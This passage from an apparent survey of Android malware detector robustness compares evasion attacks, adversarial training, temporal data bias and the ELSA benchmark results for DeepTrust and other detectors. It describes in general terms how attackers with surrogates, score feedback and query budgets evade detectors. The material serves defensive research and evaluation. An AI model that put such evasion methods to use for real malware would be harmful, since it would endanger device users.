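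| How the surrogate differs from the detector | One submission | Up to 20 label queries |
|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 59% | 97% |
| Learning algorithm | 45% | 87% |
| Features | 43% | 79% |
| Algorithm, features and training period | 41% | 73% |

Denying the attacker any feedback lowered the success rate by 32 to 43 points, about twice as much as hiding the features did. Limiting access to the detector therefore seems to protect it more than hiding its features, as long as the attacker cannot obtain a copy. Query limits and query tracking both help to limit access. Returning labels instead of scores helps less, since McFadden and colleagues' attack succeeded without the target's scores.

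These figures may understate the value of secret features, because the three feature sets in the experiment overlap heavily. On the other hand, the attacker with one submission stopped as soon as it evaded the surrogate, and might have done better by continuing.

Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from examining a system and finding its flaws. Publishing Magika made the attack on Gmail easier, but it also enabled the study that led Google to fix the problem.

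### Adversarial training

The best-known way to harden a detector is adversarial training, which means retraining it on altered malware, usually over several rounds. The aim is to choose the model's parameters φ so as to

minimise the average of max L(f_φ(x′), y), over all x′ in Δ(x)

Here *y* is the correct label, L is a penalty for wrong answers, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the training attack can produce. The developer looks for parameters that keep the penalty low even for the worst version of each app. This training offers no protection against versions outside Δ(x), and its protection against those inside depends on how well the training attack searches the set.

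Earlier research found both limits. In *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020), adversarial training helped against several grey-box attacks but not against the more capable white-box ones. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) found that training on gradient-based examples did little to stop attackers who alter real programs. It recommends generating the training examples with the kinds of changes the developer wants to defend against.

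Jafari and Shameli-Sendi re-tested several published defences with a new white-box attack designed for features that are either 0 or 1. The table gives attack success rates for attackers who know the whole defence, by the number of features they may change.

| Defence | False positives | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neural network) | 3.1% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
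| ICNN (second model only) | 10.6% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-MaxMA (adversarial training only) | 9.6% | 23% | 65% | 97% |
| PAD-SMA (both) | 10.4% | 36% | 90% | 95% |

Adversarial training clearly helped when the attacker could make only a few changes. But the hardened detectors wrongly flagged about one benign app in ten, and raising their thresholds to reduce these false alarms would make evasion easier. The experiment altered only feature vectors, so evasion may be harder for attackers who have to build working apps.

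The quality of the search mattered as well as the attacker's knowledge. Earlier research had tested PAD-SMA against 15 gradient-based attacks and reported that its accuracy stayed above 83 percent, so the attacks succeeded less than 17 percent of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute such results to researchers not tuning the attacks to each defence and adapting them poorly to yes-or-no features.

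McFadden and colleagues tested what happens when the attack changes after training. They hardened seven kinds of detector over 15 rounds, using either their own learned attack or one based on the work of Pierazzi and colleagues. The second attack always makes the change that lowers the detector's score most. All the attackers in this test had full access to the detector.

Against detectors hardened with the learned attack, that attack succeeded only 9.9 percent of the time, and the one-step-at-a-time attack succeeded 16.3 percent of the time. Hardening with the one-step-at-a-time attack worked much less well, leaving success rates of 35.6 percent for that attack and 62.4 percent for the learned one. A test that reuses the training attack can therefore be very misleading. After the random forest was hardened with the one-step-at-a-time attack, that attack succeeded on 7.8 percent of the malware,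 but the learned attack succeeded on 77.4 percent. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the many different altered versions of each app that the learned attack generates while it is still learning.

Variety did not protect the detectors against new kinds of change. The researchers repeated the hardening with only half of the code fragments that an attacker could insert. The learned attack succeeded 8.7 percent of the time when it was limited to that half, and 91.3 percent of the time when it could use all the fragments. This is the most important limit on the method's good results, because a real attacker has no reason to use only the changes that the developer anticipated.

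Hardening with the learned attack also lowered the average F-measure in the first month of use from 80.4 to 74.8 percent. Over three years, it raised the average slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5 percent, but both figures are poor because malware kept changing. Monthly updates with newly labelled apps raised the F-measure of hardened detectors to 47.9 percent, but also raised the attack success rate from 0.1 to 19.4 percent. Adding fresh attack examples to each update reduced the attack success rate to 0.6 percent.

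Those last success rates are misleadingly low because the attacker's policy stayed fixed throughout. When the attacker could train against the hardened detectors, the success rate was 9.9 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

### Old data and random splits

Many studies pool apps from several years and split them at random into training and test sets. The detector can then learn from apps that are newer than the malware in the test, which no deployed detector can do. This inflates the detector's measured performance, as in Drebin's original test.

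Random splits can also make attacks look weaker. McFadden and colleagues' attack succeeded on 70.0 percent of malware from the same year as the detector's training data, 78.7 percent a year later, 89.4 percent after two years and 95.4 percent after three. These rates cover only malware that the detectors caught before the attack, so they exclude malware the detectors already missed. Presumably the detectors caught much of the newer malware only narrowly, so it needed fewer changes to evade detection. The age of the attacker's data mattered far less, since a surrogate trained on apps from a different year worked just as well.

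Old malware collections can also distort test results. According to the survey by Berger and colleagues, at least seven attacks published from 2020 to 2022 used malware from the Drebin collection, which was then eight or more years old. Several of these studies took their benign apps from AndroZoo, which continues to grow. If the benign apps are newer than the malware, the detector may learn to separate new apps from old ones. An attack could then succeed by making malware look more modern, which would reveal little about a detector trained on apps from a single period. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android malware, reports that changes over that time reduce detectors' robustness and make them hard to keep up to date.

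The way apps are labeled also affects the result. When McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malware only if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it, rather than at least two, their attack's average success rate rose from 78.8 to 94.1 percent. They explain that the stricter labels gave the attacker better surrogate models and changed which malware was in the test.

Results from live scanners become outdated even faster. Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging antivirus against elusive Android malware over time*, repeated the same tests at five intervals and found that antivirus products adapted quickly to the hiding techniques. However, some of the new signatures also flagged the original app when it carried no malware. A later rise in detection may therefore come from crude signatures rather than a better detector.

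### Results from the ELSA benchmark

The Android competition that Sotgiu and colleagues organised in 2025 avoids several of these problems. Entrants trained detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested the detectors on apps from 2020 to 2022 and enforced the 1 percent limit on false positives.

In the feature-space track, the attacker knows Drebin's features and edits the feature vectors directly. In another track, the attacker alters real apps without knowing the features or the model. Both attackers see the detector's scores and use an evolutionary search to lower them. *DeepTrust*, which describes the detector that won the feature-space track, reports these detection rates.

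| Detector | No attack | 25 feature changes | 100 feature changes | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

How detectors rank depends on the attacker. C-PCT, which learns from apps in chronological order, did worse than Sec-SVM against edited features but three times as well against altered apps. For Drebin and Sec-SVM, an attacker who did not know the features was nearly as dangerous as one who did, though the two attackers also differed in the changes they could make.

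DeepTrust did best in every column, but the relative figures make its lead sound more reassuring than it is. The paper reports a 266 percent improvement over the next-best detector under 100 feature changes, but detection rose only from 5.4 to 19.9 percent, and four in five malicious apps still evaded it. For altered apps, the paper's introduction gives DeepTrust a 217 percent advantage over C-PCT, while the results section correctly gives 117 percent (77.7 against 35.8).

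### What a robustness claim should state

A reader needs seven facts to interpret a robustness claim, in addition to the false-positive rate. The table lists them, with DeepTrust as the example.

| Fact | Edited features | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the training data, features and classifier | Knows the features and how scores become labels | Knows neither the features nor the model |
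| Feedback | Scores | Scores |
| Query budget | Described as unlimited, but the search stops after an unstated number of rounds | Also an unstated number of rounds |
| Allowed changes | Up to 100 features, some of which the attacker can only add | Up to 100 features, by adding content or obfuscating the app |
| Functionality test | None, because the attack builds no apps | Each change must build without errors |
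| Dates of the data | Training 2017–2019, test 2020–2022 | The same |
| Attack adapted to the defence | No | No |

DeepTrust has a better record than many defences, particularly on dates and false positives. Its functionality test is weak because it checks only that the apps build, but if some of the altered apps were broken, this would affect every detector in the comparison.

The lack of an adapted attack is more serious. DeepTrust uses two neural networks trained differently. A strongly hardened network examines the app first, and if it is not confident that the app is malware, the second network may decide instead. The system returns the score of whichever network decided. According to the paper, this makes the decision "unpredictable for an attacker", which would hamper a search that follows the returned score. An attacker with a copy of both networks would not depend on that score.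 PAD-SMA also looked strong until the attacker knew about its second model, so a white-box test of DeepTrust could give a very different result.

DeepTrust's designers also tuned it against simulated attacks with the competition's limits of 25, 50 and 100 changes. It wrongly flagged 0.98 percent of benign apps, compared with 0.44 percent for Sec-SVM and 0.36 percent for Drebin, so those two detectors could have caught somewhat more malware with lower thresholds. Neither point is likely to explain all of DeepTrust's lead.

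The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion, which describes a defence against "sophisticated, real-world threats". The narrower claim might read: "After training on apps from 2017 to 2019, and with a false-positive rate of 0.98 percent, DeepTrust detected 20 percent of malware from 2020 to 2022 when an attacker could change up to 100 features. The attacker knew DeepTrust's features and saw its scores, but did not adapt to its two-network design."
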